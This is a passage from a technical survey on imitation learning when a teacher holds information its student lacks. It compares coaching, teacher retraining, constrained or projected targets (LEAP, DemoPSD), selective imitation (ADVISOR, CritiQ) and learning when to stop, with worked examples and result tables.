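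Suppose the learner gives three actions scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, and their losses are 0, 0.2 and 0.9. With $\lambda=1$, the totals are 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2, so the coach's target is the second action, which is slightly worse than the best one but much easier for the learner. One round later, $\lambda$ is 0.37. If the scores have not changed, the totals are 0.04, 0.02 and −0.64, and the target is the best action.

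"Imitation Learning by Coaching" (He et al.) tested coaching on programs that decide which measurements are worth taking before they classify an object. The expert already knew each object's class and chose measurements that indicated it, even at the start, when the objects looked nearly the same to the learner. On three datasets, coaching earned more reward than DAgger in almost every setting, and its performance changed more smoothly from round to round. The learner still did much worse than the expert.

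The coaching theorem bounds the learner's loss by how well the best policy in the class can match the coach, rather than the expert. Once $\lambda$ is small enough, the coach chooses the same actions as the expert, so over many rounds this bound is nearly the same as the one for imitating the expert directly. Coaching gives the learner easier targets early on, but the final target is still the expert.

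Other methods change the target permanently by retraining the teacher. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, describe a 2021 method by Warrington and colleagues that exposes the teacher, during its own training, to the student's attempts. Song and colleagues describe the aim of this kind of method as refining the expert repeatedly to reduce misspecification. Messikommer and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward, so that it maximises

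$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_T}\big[\,r(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)\,\big].$$

The penalty steers the teacher away from situations where the student cannot predict its actions. It also pulls the teacher's action in each situation toward the student's. Generating a camera image at every step would be slow, so another network estimates the student's action from the teacher's inputs. The teacher and student also share the final network layer, which turns internal features into actions.

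In one test, a safe path led through a maze of lava, but the student could not tell the path from the lava. An ordinary teacher took the path, and students trained by behaviour cloning and DAgger could not follow it. The penalised teacher walked around the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test run.

Two harder tests used cameras. The table shows how often the students succeeded.

| Training | Drone avoiding obstacles | Robot arm opening a drawer |
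|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5% | 16% |
| DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| Shared layer, no penalty | 38% | 61% |
| Shared layer and penalty | 46% | 88% |

The drone's teacher learned to point its camera in the direction of flight, and the arm's teacher learned to keep the drawer handle visible. But most of the drone's improvement over DAgger came from the shared layer. The penalty added 8 points, which is within the variation between the three training runs. The 27-point gain on the drawer, measured over five runs, is better evidence that adapting the teacher helps.

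The penalty measures disagreement only in situations the teacher reaches, which is a weakness. In the lighthouse problem, a student that watches the teacher's walks is unsure only of the first step, since the teacher then keeps going the same way. The total disagreement is therefore $\ln 2$, or 0.69, however long the walk. Searching for the goal would take 9 extra steps on average with ten squares on each side, and 99 with a hundred. If the teacher loses one point per step, it will demonstrate a search only if $\lambda$ is above about 13 in the first case and 143 in the second.

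Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, hide the private information from the teacher instead. One encoder network compresses the teacher's observations into a short code, and another does the same for the student's. Training pulls together the two codes from the same moment and pushes apart codes from different moments, so the codes keep mainly the information that both views contain. The teacher learns by reinforcement, using only its code as input. The reward is not used to train the encoders, because they could then learn to include the private information in the codes again.

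They compared this with behaviour cloning and the penalised teacher on two simulated tasks. In a grid, the teacher saw all eight surrounding squares, while the student saw only the three in front of it. In a room, the teacher knew where every box was, while the student had a camera with a limited view.

| Method | Grid, teacher | Grid, student | Room, teacher | Room, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
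| Behaviour cloning | 100% | 19% | 100% | 47% |
| Penalised teacher | 91% | 72% | 94% | 51% |
| Shared encoding | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |

The results are very good, but Mammadov and colleagues designed the comparison around tasks that expose the imitation gap. Their theory also assumes that the parts unique to each view are unrelated once the shared part is known. The teacher loses some of its advantage too, because it now has to solve the task with roughly the student's information, although it works from a compact code instead of raw images.

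### Constraining the teacher's advice

Developers often cannot retrain the teacher, especially when it is a commercial language model, but they can still constrain its advice. *Better than Your Teacher* defines a constrained expert as the policy closest to a fully informed expert among those within a KL divergence of $\delta$ from the same expert without the hidden information. When the limit matters, the solution is a weighted geometric average,

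$$q(a)\;\propto\;\pi_T(a\mid s)^{1-\alpha}\;\pi_T(a\mid h)^{\alpha},$$

where $s$ is the full situation and $h$ is the history that the learner sees. A smaller $\delta$ means a larger $\alpha$ and a target closer to the uninformed expert.

Suppose a student learns from this expert's advice on its own attempts, as in DAgger. Compared with the fully informed expert, its loss per step is at most

$$\underbrace{\tfrac1T\big[J(\pi_T)-J(q)\big]}_{\text{the teacher is weaker}}\;+\;\underbrace{C\sqrt{2\delta}}_{\text{the student cannot match it}}$$

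plus a term that vanishes with more rounds of training. Here $J$ is total reward, $T$ is the length of the episode and $C$ is the most that one departure from the constrained expert can cost. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.02 to 0.005 halves $\sqrt{2\delta}$ from 0.2 to 0.1, but it also makes the teacher weaker and can raise $C$. The best bound usually lies somewhere in between. The proof assumes that the student can represent the uninformed expert, so it covers missing information but not missing capacity.

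The paper's method, LEAP, only approximates this expert. Its teacher was GPT-4o, whose probabilities the researchers could not see, so they instructed it to use the hidden facts without revealing them. In one test, a text game set in a house, the student searches every drawer for a phone that the teacher has been told is on a desk. The teacher rewrites the student's reasoning to note that phones are commonly found on desks and suggest looking there.

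The student, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 65.7% of unfamiliar games after behaviour cloning and 91.8% after three rounds of LEAP. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of constraining the teacher, because LEAP also trained on the student's own attempts. A more direct test used five versions of the teacher, each prompted to use the hidden facts more freely than the last. After one round, the student succeeded in 73.1% of games with the most restricted teacher, 91.0% with the middle one and 5.2% with the least restricted one. The last student did far worse than before the corrections, although its teacher suggested good actions.

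In *Steer, Don't Tell*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026) use a stricter constraint, student-support projection, which removes any token the student is unlikely to write. At each position, they remove every token to which the student gives a probability of 2% or less, then rescale the teacher's probabilities for the remaining tokens to sum to one. The result has the lowest reverse KL divergence from the teacher of any distribution over the remaining tokens.

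Suppose a student is about to begin the next step of an algebra solution, and its teacher is the same model with a hint in its prompt. For simplicity, suppose only four tokens are possible.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Projected | Blend, 15% student | Blend, 50% student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Expand" | 70% | 10% | 18% | 17% | 39% |
| "Factor" | 25% | 30% | 55% | 36% | 40% |
| "Substitute" | 4% | 15% | 27% | 15% | 11% |
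| "According" | 1% | 45% | 0% | 32% | 10% |

The teacher's most likely continuation is "According to the hint", which makes no sense for a student without a hint. Projection removes "According" and divides the teacher's other probabilities by 0.55, their total. The teacher gives "Factor" three times the probability of "Expand", and the projected target keeps that ratio, even though the student gives "Expand" the higher probability. If the teacher gives no probability to any of the remaining tokens, the student chooses the next token unaided. The last two columns show geometric blends of teacher and student, which make "According" less likely without removing it.

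Wu and colleagues used projection on problems where reinforcement learning had stalled. Their 8-billion-parameter model had failed all 64 attempts at each of 197 problems. The model compared each failed attempt with a reference solution and wrote itself a hint that left out the answer. The researchers then looked for a position where the hint greatly changed the model's predictions, kept the attempt up to that point, and generated the rest from the projected distribution. If the new attempt also failed, they repeated the process, for up to four rounds.

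This produced correct solutions to 147 of the 197 problems before any further training. They fine-tuned the model on those solutions and resumed reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics contests.

| Method | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 52.2% | 61.9% |
| Imitating solutions written with the reference in view | 47.7% | 62.0% |
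| On-policy self-distillation | 53.0% | 64.1% |
| Imitating projected solutions | 57.4% | 66.8% |

The methods in the second and fourth rows both used fine-tuning on correct solutions followed by reinforcement learning, so those rows give the closest comparison between ordinary and reachable targets. Each score is the best that method reached at any point in training. This makes every method look better, probably self-distillation most of all, since its performance soon declined.

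*DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) blends the teacher with the student instead of removing tokens. Its target is a geometric average like LEAP's, but with the student's probabilities in place of the uninformed expert's. The student's weight, $\alpha$, is zero when teacher and student agree and rises with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, up to a limit of 0.15. In the algebra example, the two disagree enough for $\alpha$ to reach that limit, but the probability of "According" falls only from 45% to 32%.

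The DemoPSD experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter model on science questions in four fields. Average accuracy was 60.5% with reinforcement learning, 63.4% with ordinary self-distillation and 65.1% with DemoPSD. The gap between DemoPSD and ordinary self-distillation was larger on a separate test of graduate-level questions, where DemoPSD finished at 54.4% and ordinary self-distillation at 46.5%. In chemistry, ordinary self-distillation fell from 40.5% to 28.6% on that test as training continued.

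These gains are surprisingly large for such a small change. Li and colleagues show that part of the update cancels because the target contains the student's own probabilities. This leaves the ordinary update multiplied by $1-\alpha$, which is at least 85% as large as before. If $\alpha$ were the same for every token, the student would move toward the same result slightly more slowly, so DemoPSD's benefit must come from giving a little less weight to the tokens where teacher and student disagree most. The researchers also tuned how quickly $\alpha$ rises in each field, and one of the two settings they report for biology did no better than ordinary self-distillation.

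Blending also cannot supply behaviour that the teacher never shows. Suppose the lighthouse student steps left or right at random, while the teacher gives the correct direction 99% probability. An equal blend gives it 91%. Averaged over the two possible goals, left and right are still equally likely. The blend lowers the student's irreducible loss from 0.64 to 0.39 per decision but does not help the student find the goal. LEAP's teacher could do better because it was free to write a general reason for looking in one place before another.

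### Choosing among correct answers

A developer can also leave the teacher's answers unchanged and select the ones that suit the student. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and Shen, 2026) does this for mathematics problems, with the large model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher.

The student first attempts each problem five times. The teacher is then prompted to address the misconception from several angles if the student often gives the same wrong answer, to use a clear method if its wrong answers vary, or to make a minimal repair if it is usually right. The teacher writes five corrections of one failed attempt, keeping any correct beginning. The method discards corrections with the wrong final answer and, from the rest, selects the one whose first eight sentences after the mistake have the highest average log probability under the student.

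Scoring only the opening matters because the later steps of a correction are often easy to predict. Suppose two corrections are each 500 tokens long. The first averages −0.5 per token over its opening 100 tokens and −0.3 afterwards, while the second averages −1.2 and then −0.1. Over the whole text, the second scores slightly higher, at −0.32 compared with −0.34, but its opening, where the student has to leave its mistaken path, is much harder.

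Zhu and colleagues trained two students on the same problems, with one correct answer per problem. The table gives average accuracy on five tests.

| Training answer | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own solution | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| Random correct correction | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| Correction with the most likely opening | 79.0% | 80.0% |

Selecting corrections by their opening added 2.4 and 1.0 points over selecting randomly from the same set, which is fairly direct evidence that reachability matters. Scoring the whole correction gave Llama an accuracy of only 77.3%. Replacing the tailored prompts with a single general one lowered Llama's accuracy to 72.9%, so the prompts mattered more than the scoring.

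This method picks the correction that the student is most likely to produce, out of up to five, but it sets no minimum probability, so even that correction may be very unlikely. It also discards any problem that the teacher fails to solve. On MATH, the hardest of the five tests, both students scored about 2 to 3 points lower than students trained with LEMMA, a rival method that also learns from errors.

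### What a nearer target gives up

Making a target easier to reach can limit how well the learner performs. Christiano's game shows this most clearly, since Arthur never learns anything that Hugh cannot also do in the same way. In the grid experiment, the penalty reduced the teacher's success from 100% to 91%. But performance need not fall if another way of doing the task works equally well. The teacher that kept the drawer handle visible earned more reward than the unpenalised teacher, perhaps because it learned to grasp the handle without repeated attempts.

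Removing unlikely steps can also remove necessary ones. In the algebra example, suppose the student had just made a mistake and the fourth token were "Wait" instead of "According". The teacher's recommendation would be correct, but projection would still delete the token. Wu and colleagues measured part of this loss by varying the floor. For this test, they had the model write one new solution to each of the 197 problems, guided by a reference solution without its final answer.

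| Probability floor | Problems solved | Mentions of a hint or reference, per solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 0.04 |
| 2% | 31 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 46 | 0.33 |
| 0.1% | 119 | 2.02 |

With a lower floor, the teacher solved many more problems, but its solutions referred more often to information the student would not have. With the full method's hints and 16 attempts per problem, the unrestricted teacher solved 92.9% of the problems, compared with 32.0% under projection in a single round. The unrestricted teacher also mentioned the hint or reference about 25 times per attempt, while projected attempts almost never did. Many of the solutions lost under projection were therefore probably poor training targets. The experiment doesn't show how many contained sound reasoning to which the student merely assigned low probability.

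The floor also doesn't make a whole solution likely, because a long run of tokens, each with a probability just above 2%, is still extremely improbable. Fine-tuning still has to raise the probability of the steps that projection makes possible for the student.

Choosing targets close to the student may reinforce its existing habits. In the extreme case, the target is the answer the student would have written anyway. Zhu and colleagues guard against this by using only correct answers to problems that the student sometimes gets wrong. That protection is weaker where nobody can check the answer, as with the biographies in which models trained on their own guesses. However, DemoPSD provides some evidence that keeping part of the student's own distribution may preserve useful variety. With 16 attempts per question, its students found at least one correct answer 82.1% of the time, compared with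 79.3% under ordinary self-distillation.

A target that suits the learner today will be too easy once the learner improves. Wu and colleagues found that moving the target in stages helped even before they changed the model's weights. With the same limit on new attempts, correcting 16 failed attempts over up to four rounds solved 147 problems, while correcting 64 failed attempts once each solved 102. LEAP collects new corrections after each round of training, but the student did not improve after every round. On a shopping task, its score rose from 29.4 to 51.8 after the first round and 61.8 after the second. In the house game, its success rate rose from 65.7% to 91.0%, fell to 83.6%, and recovered to 91.8%. Developers therefore need to test the student after every round and keep the best version.

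## When is it better to imitate selectively, or not at all?

Developers cannot always change the teacher's behavior. The teacher may be a fixed shortest-path program, for example, or a person who won't change their habits. In such cases, developers can have the learner imitate the teacher only where copying works.

### Weighing the teacher against the reward

Weihs and colleagues built ADVISOR, which trains two policies with the same observations, for problems such as Poisoned Doors. The main policy is the one used after training. The auxiliary policy is trained only to copy the teacher, and its failures suggest where the main policy could not copy the teacher either. Each round of training has four steps.

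1. The main policy acts, and the program records its observations and rewards.
2. At each step, the program compares the teacher's action with the auxiliary policy's prediction.
3. The difference sets a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the prediction was good.
4. The auxiliary policy trains on imitation alone. The main policy trains on imitation with weight $w$ and on reward with weight $1-w$.

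The main policy's loss is

$$\mathbb E\big[\,w(s)\,\mathrm{CE}(s)+(1-w(s))\,L_{\text{reward}}(s)\,\big],\qquad w(s)=e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_{\text{aux}})},$$

where CE is the cross-entropy between teacher and main policy, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls. If the teacher always takes one action and the auxiliary policy gives that action probability $p$, the weight is $p^\alpha$. With $\alpha=4$, it is 96% when $p$ is 0.99 and 66% when $p$ is 0.9. In the lighthouse problem, $p$ is 0.5 until an end comes into view, so the weight is only 6% and the learner relies on reward to learn how to search. Once it sees an end, it can copy the teacher's walk to the goal.

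Weihs and colleagues tested ADVISOR on thirteen tasks. In eight of them, the student crosses a grid of lava or walls and sees only nearby squares, while the teacher knows the whole map. In some versions, the student starts in the dark and has to press a switch to see, which the teacher never does because it already knows the way. In others, the teacher's advice becomes random near the goal. The table shows the best score for each kind of method, with ten random training settings to choose from. The maximum score is 1.

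| Task | Reward only | Imitation only | Both, combined in standard ways | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Lava, random advice near the goal | 0 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Lava, switch lights one step | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Lava, switch lights the whole episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Walls | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Walls, random advice near the goal | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
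| Walls, switch lights one step | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Walls, switch lights the whole episode | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The standard combinations include imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and a fixed mixture of the two losses. They did about as well as ADVISOR on the plain versions, but much worse when the student had to do something the teacher never demonstrated.

Weihs and colleagues designed some of these tasks to expose the imitation gap. The tasks in simulated homes are a fairer test because other researchers designed them. The table gives success rates.

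| Training | Reach given coordinates | Find an object, after 10% of training | Find an object, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.0% | 11.1% | 31.6% |
| Imitation only | 76.7% | 8.8% | 13.6% |
| Sum of the two losses | 78.2% | 11.7% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 88.2% | 22.7% | 29.9% |

When the agent had to find an object, adding an imitation loss at a fixed weight did much worse than using reward alone. ADVISOR learned faster than reinforcement learning but ended with a slightly lower success rate and slightly more efficient routes. It did best on a task in which three agents spread out over three landmarks. On the two-dimensional lighthouse task, its episodes stayed short even when the teacher could see much farther than the student.

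Some of ADVISOR's advantage may be unrelated to the imitation gap. In one lighthouse test, the teacher and student could both see five squares. ADVISOR came close to the best possible result in all 25 runs, compared with 52% for behaviour cloning and 24% for DAgger. Weihs and colleagues suspect that the reward encouraged early exploration, which took the student to places where imitation is easier.

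### When the weight is wrong

The auxiliary policy may fail to predict the teacher only because it hasn't trained for long enough. With four possible actions, an untrained auxiliary policy gives the teacher's choice a probability of about 25%, so with $\alpha=4$ the imitation weight is 0.4%. ADVISOR therefore relies almost entirely on reward at first, when the policy is least likely to find any. The weight rises as the auxiliary policy learns. Weihs and colleagues suggest forecasting how well the auxiliary policy will eventually do, but they did not test this. Training can also begin with ordinary imitation, although this makes Poisoned Doors harder.

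The weight can also differ between situations that look the same to the student. Suppose the teacher goes right in 90% of them and left in the other 10%, and the auxiliary policy has learned these proportions. With $\alpha=4$, the imitation weight is 66% when the teacher goes right and 0.01% when it goes left. Imitation then pushes the student to go right nearly every time, and only the reward can correct this. Averaging the KL divergence over these situations would give each a weight of 27%. Weihs and colleagues describe this alternative, but their experiments used the simpler version.

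A more basic problem is that a teacher can be easy to predict and still be a bad example for the student to follow. Suppose a corridor leads past a wall map to a fork. The teacher knows the way, so it always walks past the map. The student can copy this perfectly, so the imitation weight stays near 1. The weight drops at the fork, but by then the student has missed the map. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) distinguishes the imitation gap from the "optimality gap", which matters more for control and is the difference in performance between the imitator and the best policy available to the student. ADVISOR estimates only the imitation gap, one step at a time.

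Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, call an expert "impossibly good" if its extra information lets it earn more reward than any policy without that information. They give criteria that such an expert must meet for a learner to recover its own best policy from the expert's advice alone. The lighthouse teacher cannot meet them, because averaging its advice produces a random walk. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for copying an impossibly good expert to work.

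For experts that don't meet the criteria, Walsman and colleagues propose Elf Distillation, short for "Explorer Learning from Follower". A follower learns from the expert, and an explorer learns from both the follower and the environment's reward. In the lighthouse example, the explorer could learn from the follower to walk to a visible goal, but it would need reward to learn to keep going until it saw an end. Elf Distillation outperformed several strong baselines in grid worlds and in environments based on the video game *Doom*.

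### Asking for help only after going wrong

A learner can also be selective about when it asks the teacher. *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a coin hidden in one of three closed boxes. The teacher knows which box holds the coin and walks straight to it. A student trained on recordings of the teacher picks a box and gets stuck if it is empty. DAgger makes this worse, because the teacher's advice conflicts from one episode to the next, and the student dithers as it would in the lighthouse example.

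CritiQ queries the teacher only in states that the teacher's demonstrations did not cover, such as standing in front of an empty box. It starts from behaviour cloning and trains a discriminator to tell the student's states from the teacher's. When the discriminator flags a state as unlike the teacher's, CritiQ queries the teacher for an action and adds it to the student's training data. These actions cover the part of a search that is missing from an all-knowing teacher's demonstrations. In the lighthouse, a student trained on demonstrations already walks to one end. CritiQ could teach it to turn back if the goal isn't there, provided the student remembers which end it has checked.

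Kim and colleagues argue that each round of DAgger increases the error caused by conflicting labels. Their formula cannot hold indefinitely, because the total error it gives grows without limit, while the conflict in any state has a maximum, reached when the teacher's possible actions are equally common. But the basic point is sound, since recordings may show a consistent walk to one box while DAgger's labels along the way contradict it.

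Their other method, ReTRy, learns from reward and chooses where practice begins. At first the student practises from states the teacher visited. The teacher then takes over from states the student has reached, and the states along the teacher's path become new starting points. Unlike GUITAR in its main experiments, ReTRy doesn't need a finished student policy to supply these states.

The experiments in *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers* covered three tasks and included both simulated and real robots.

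| Method | What the student learned to do | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Follow one of the demonstrations | 1 in $C$, for $C$ hidden possibilities |
| DAgger | Oscillate between possibilities | – |
| CritiQ | Search several possibilities | 100% on most tasks |
| ReTRy | Search all possibilities | 100% on all tasks |

CritiQ did less well when the robot searched a set of drawers, a long task that needs precise movements, because small errors built up. ReTRy completed that task, but it took about 400 minutes of training to reach the medium level of search that CritiQ reached within 100, and about 500 to search thoroughly. These results show that asking less often can help, but both methods depend on the student being able to undo its mistakes, which Poisoned Doors does not allow.

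### Stopping instead of guessing

Some mistakes are too serious to learn from, so it may be better for the learner to stop before it makes one. Goel, Pei and Wang study this option in *Learning When to Stop*. Their learner has full recordings of the expert in one environment and recordings without actions in another. For example, a developer might have detailed driving data from one city but only dashcam footage from another. The learner should rarely stop in the first environment, and in the second it should do about as well as the expert while it keeps acting.

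Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, first finds every policy in the class that agrees with all the recorded actions. It picks one to act and a small group of others as validators. The learner follows the acting policy until a validator would take a different action, then stops. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator similarly asks for help when plausible models of the demonstrator disagree.

The expert is one of the candidate policies, but we don't know which one. The algorithm needs validators that will object by the time the acting policy departs from the expert. If we draw 19 validators and one further policy at random from the same distribution, then by symmetry the further policy is the first to object at most one time in 20. A result from game theory extends this to a way of choosing validators that works for every candidate, including the expert. With 95% confidence and a tolerance of 0.1,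 the algorithm needs at most 140 validators, however long the episode is.

Halving the permitted error takes about four times as much data for deterministic policies. For policies that act partly at random, one disagreement means little, so the learner adds up small differences until they exceed a limit. Halving the error for these policies takes at least eight times as many labelled recordings, and the current guarantee may require 32 times as many. Goel, Pei and Wang also prove a guarantee for the case where the expert takes over when the learner stops. It limits how often the learner hands over a situation that even the expert can't rescue, such as a car already skidding towards a wall.

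Under misspecification, the expert is not among the candidates, and perhaps no policy agrees with all the recordings. The algorithm then penalises disagreement with the recordings instead of ruling policies out. The guarantee weakens as misspecification grows. The measure is again the lowest probability of departing from the expert at least once in an episode, but each policy now counts at the worse of its two environments:

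$$\Delta=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\max\big(d_{\text{first}}(\pi),\,d_{\text{second}}(\pi)\big),$$

where each $d$ is the probability in one environment. This can be large even when the policy nearly always agrees with the expert. If the best policy departs once in 1,000 steps, independently at each step, $\Delta$ is about 10% for episodes of 100 steps and 63% for episodes of 1,000. In the lighthouse problem it is at least 50%, because a deterministic student's first step is wrong half the time. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the learner can nearly match the expert and the surroundings have changed, and least useful when the teacher relies on hidden information.

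### What each method needs

| Method | Reward | Teaching | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | Yes | None | Some chance of finding the reward |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Yes | Recordings are enough | Habits the learner can unlearn |
| ADVISOR | Yes | Usually a teacher that answers at every step | – |
| Elf Distillation | Yes | Expert advice | – |
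| CritiQ | No | A teacher that answers in unfamiliar states | Mistakes the learner can undo |
| ReTRy | Yes | A teacher that can take over from the student | Resets to chosen states |
| SeqRejectron | No | Recordings, some without actions | Permission and a safe way to stop |

ADVISOR also has a version that uses recordings and alternates between practice with reward and weighted imitation. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) argues that some existing remedies waste much of the teacher's knowledge, and proposes training a "possibly good" teacher that the learner can imitate.

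Developers can also use hidden information without imitating anyone. In asymmetric actor-critic methods, the policy receives only the information it will have when it acts, but a second network, which estimates future reward during training, receives the full state. Song and colleagues say that more demanding methods of this kind are necessary when the learner has to act purely to gather information, as in the lighthouse example.

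### Following an unreachable teacher for a while

Reinforcement learning is not affected by a teacher's conflicting advice, but it learns little if it never finds a reward. In the plain lava task it scored 0, while imitation scored 0.88, even though the teacher saw the whole map and the student did not. A teacher that the student cannot fully match can therefore still be well worth imitating if the student can copy most of its route.

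In theory, access to the hidden state during training can also greatly reduce the number of samples a learner needs. Song and colleagues consider problems in which the last $L$ observations and actions are enough to identify the hidden state. With $A$ possible actions, a learner without this access may need on the order of $A^L$ samples, or about a million with four actions and $L=10$. With access, the number grows only polynomially. But this assumes that the learner can eventually infer the hidden state available to the teacher.

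*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a way to use a teacher mainly for exploration. Each new generation of game-playing agents copies a teacher only on steps that follow a state without reward:

$$\ell_t=(1-r_{t-1})\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi).$$

The imitation loss is zero if the previous state gave a reward of 1, so the agent can then depart from the teacher. The loss has a weight of 4 for the first 4 billion steps of each generation and 0 afterwards. The teacher therefore helps the agent find rewards but doesn't determine its final policy. This schedule would not be enough in Poisoned Doors, where the student would still have to find the code by chance.

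In 2023, Idan Shenfeld, who led work on another method that combines a teacher with trial and error, told MIT News that the combination can solve very difficult tasks that neither approach can solve alone. ADVISOR's results in the dark lava grids support this, but the standard ways of combining the two also failed there, so success depends heavily on how they are combined.

### Mixing imitation and reward in language models

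Experiments with language models also suggest that adding an imitation loss can reduce performance. In Yang and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning plus a self-distillation loss did worse than reinforcement learning alone. Yu and colleagues gave a hint to both teacher and student, so that neither had more information than the other. When the student imitated the teacher equally at every token, it improved less than with ordinary on-policy distillation.

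*EvoOPD* (2026) describes a more selective method, similar to CritiQ. The student answers each question several times, and a checker finds the wrong answers. A stronger model then locates the unresolved error in each wrong answer and writes guidance about it, without giving the final answer or a complete corrected solution. The guidance affects training only on the tokens around the error. If the error occupies 30 tokens of a 500-token answer, the other 470 receive no extra supervision. Correct answers also receive none. The method needs a reliable checker and a stronger model that can find the error.

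*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) instead trains a teacher to explore. This "explorer" starts as a copy of the base model and learns by reinforcement, with a bonus for novel solutions. Even a novel incorrect solution receives a lower reward than any correct one. The method filters the explorer's correct solutions and limits how many come from problems the explorer solves often. A fresh copy of the base model, the student, imitates the selected solutions, then continues with ordinary reinforcement learning. The student gets examples it might rarely have found itself, without having to keep the explorer's tendency to produce novel solutions.

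Testing whether a hint helps in a mixture of reward and distillation requires separating the hint's effect from the effect of having a teacher. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) describes a suitable test on physics problems. An 8-billion-parameter student trains on reward plus a capped KL divergence from its teacher, a frozen copy of the student's starting version that sees a matching version of the problem with the correct formula included. One control gives the teacher only the student's prompt, and another gives it the wrong formula. These controls can show whether the correct formula matters, but not whether the mixture beats training without distillation, because that comparison also involves a different training pipeline.
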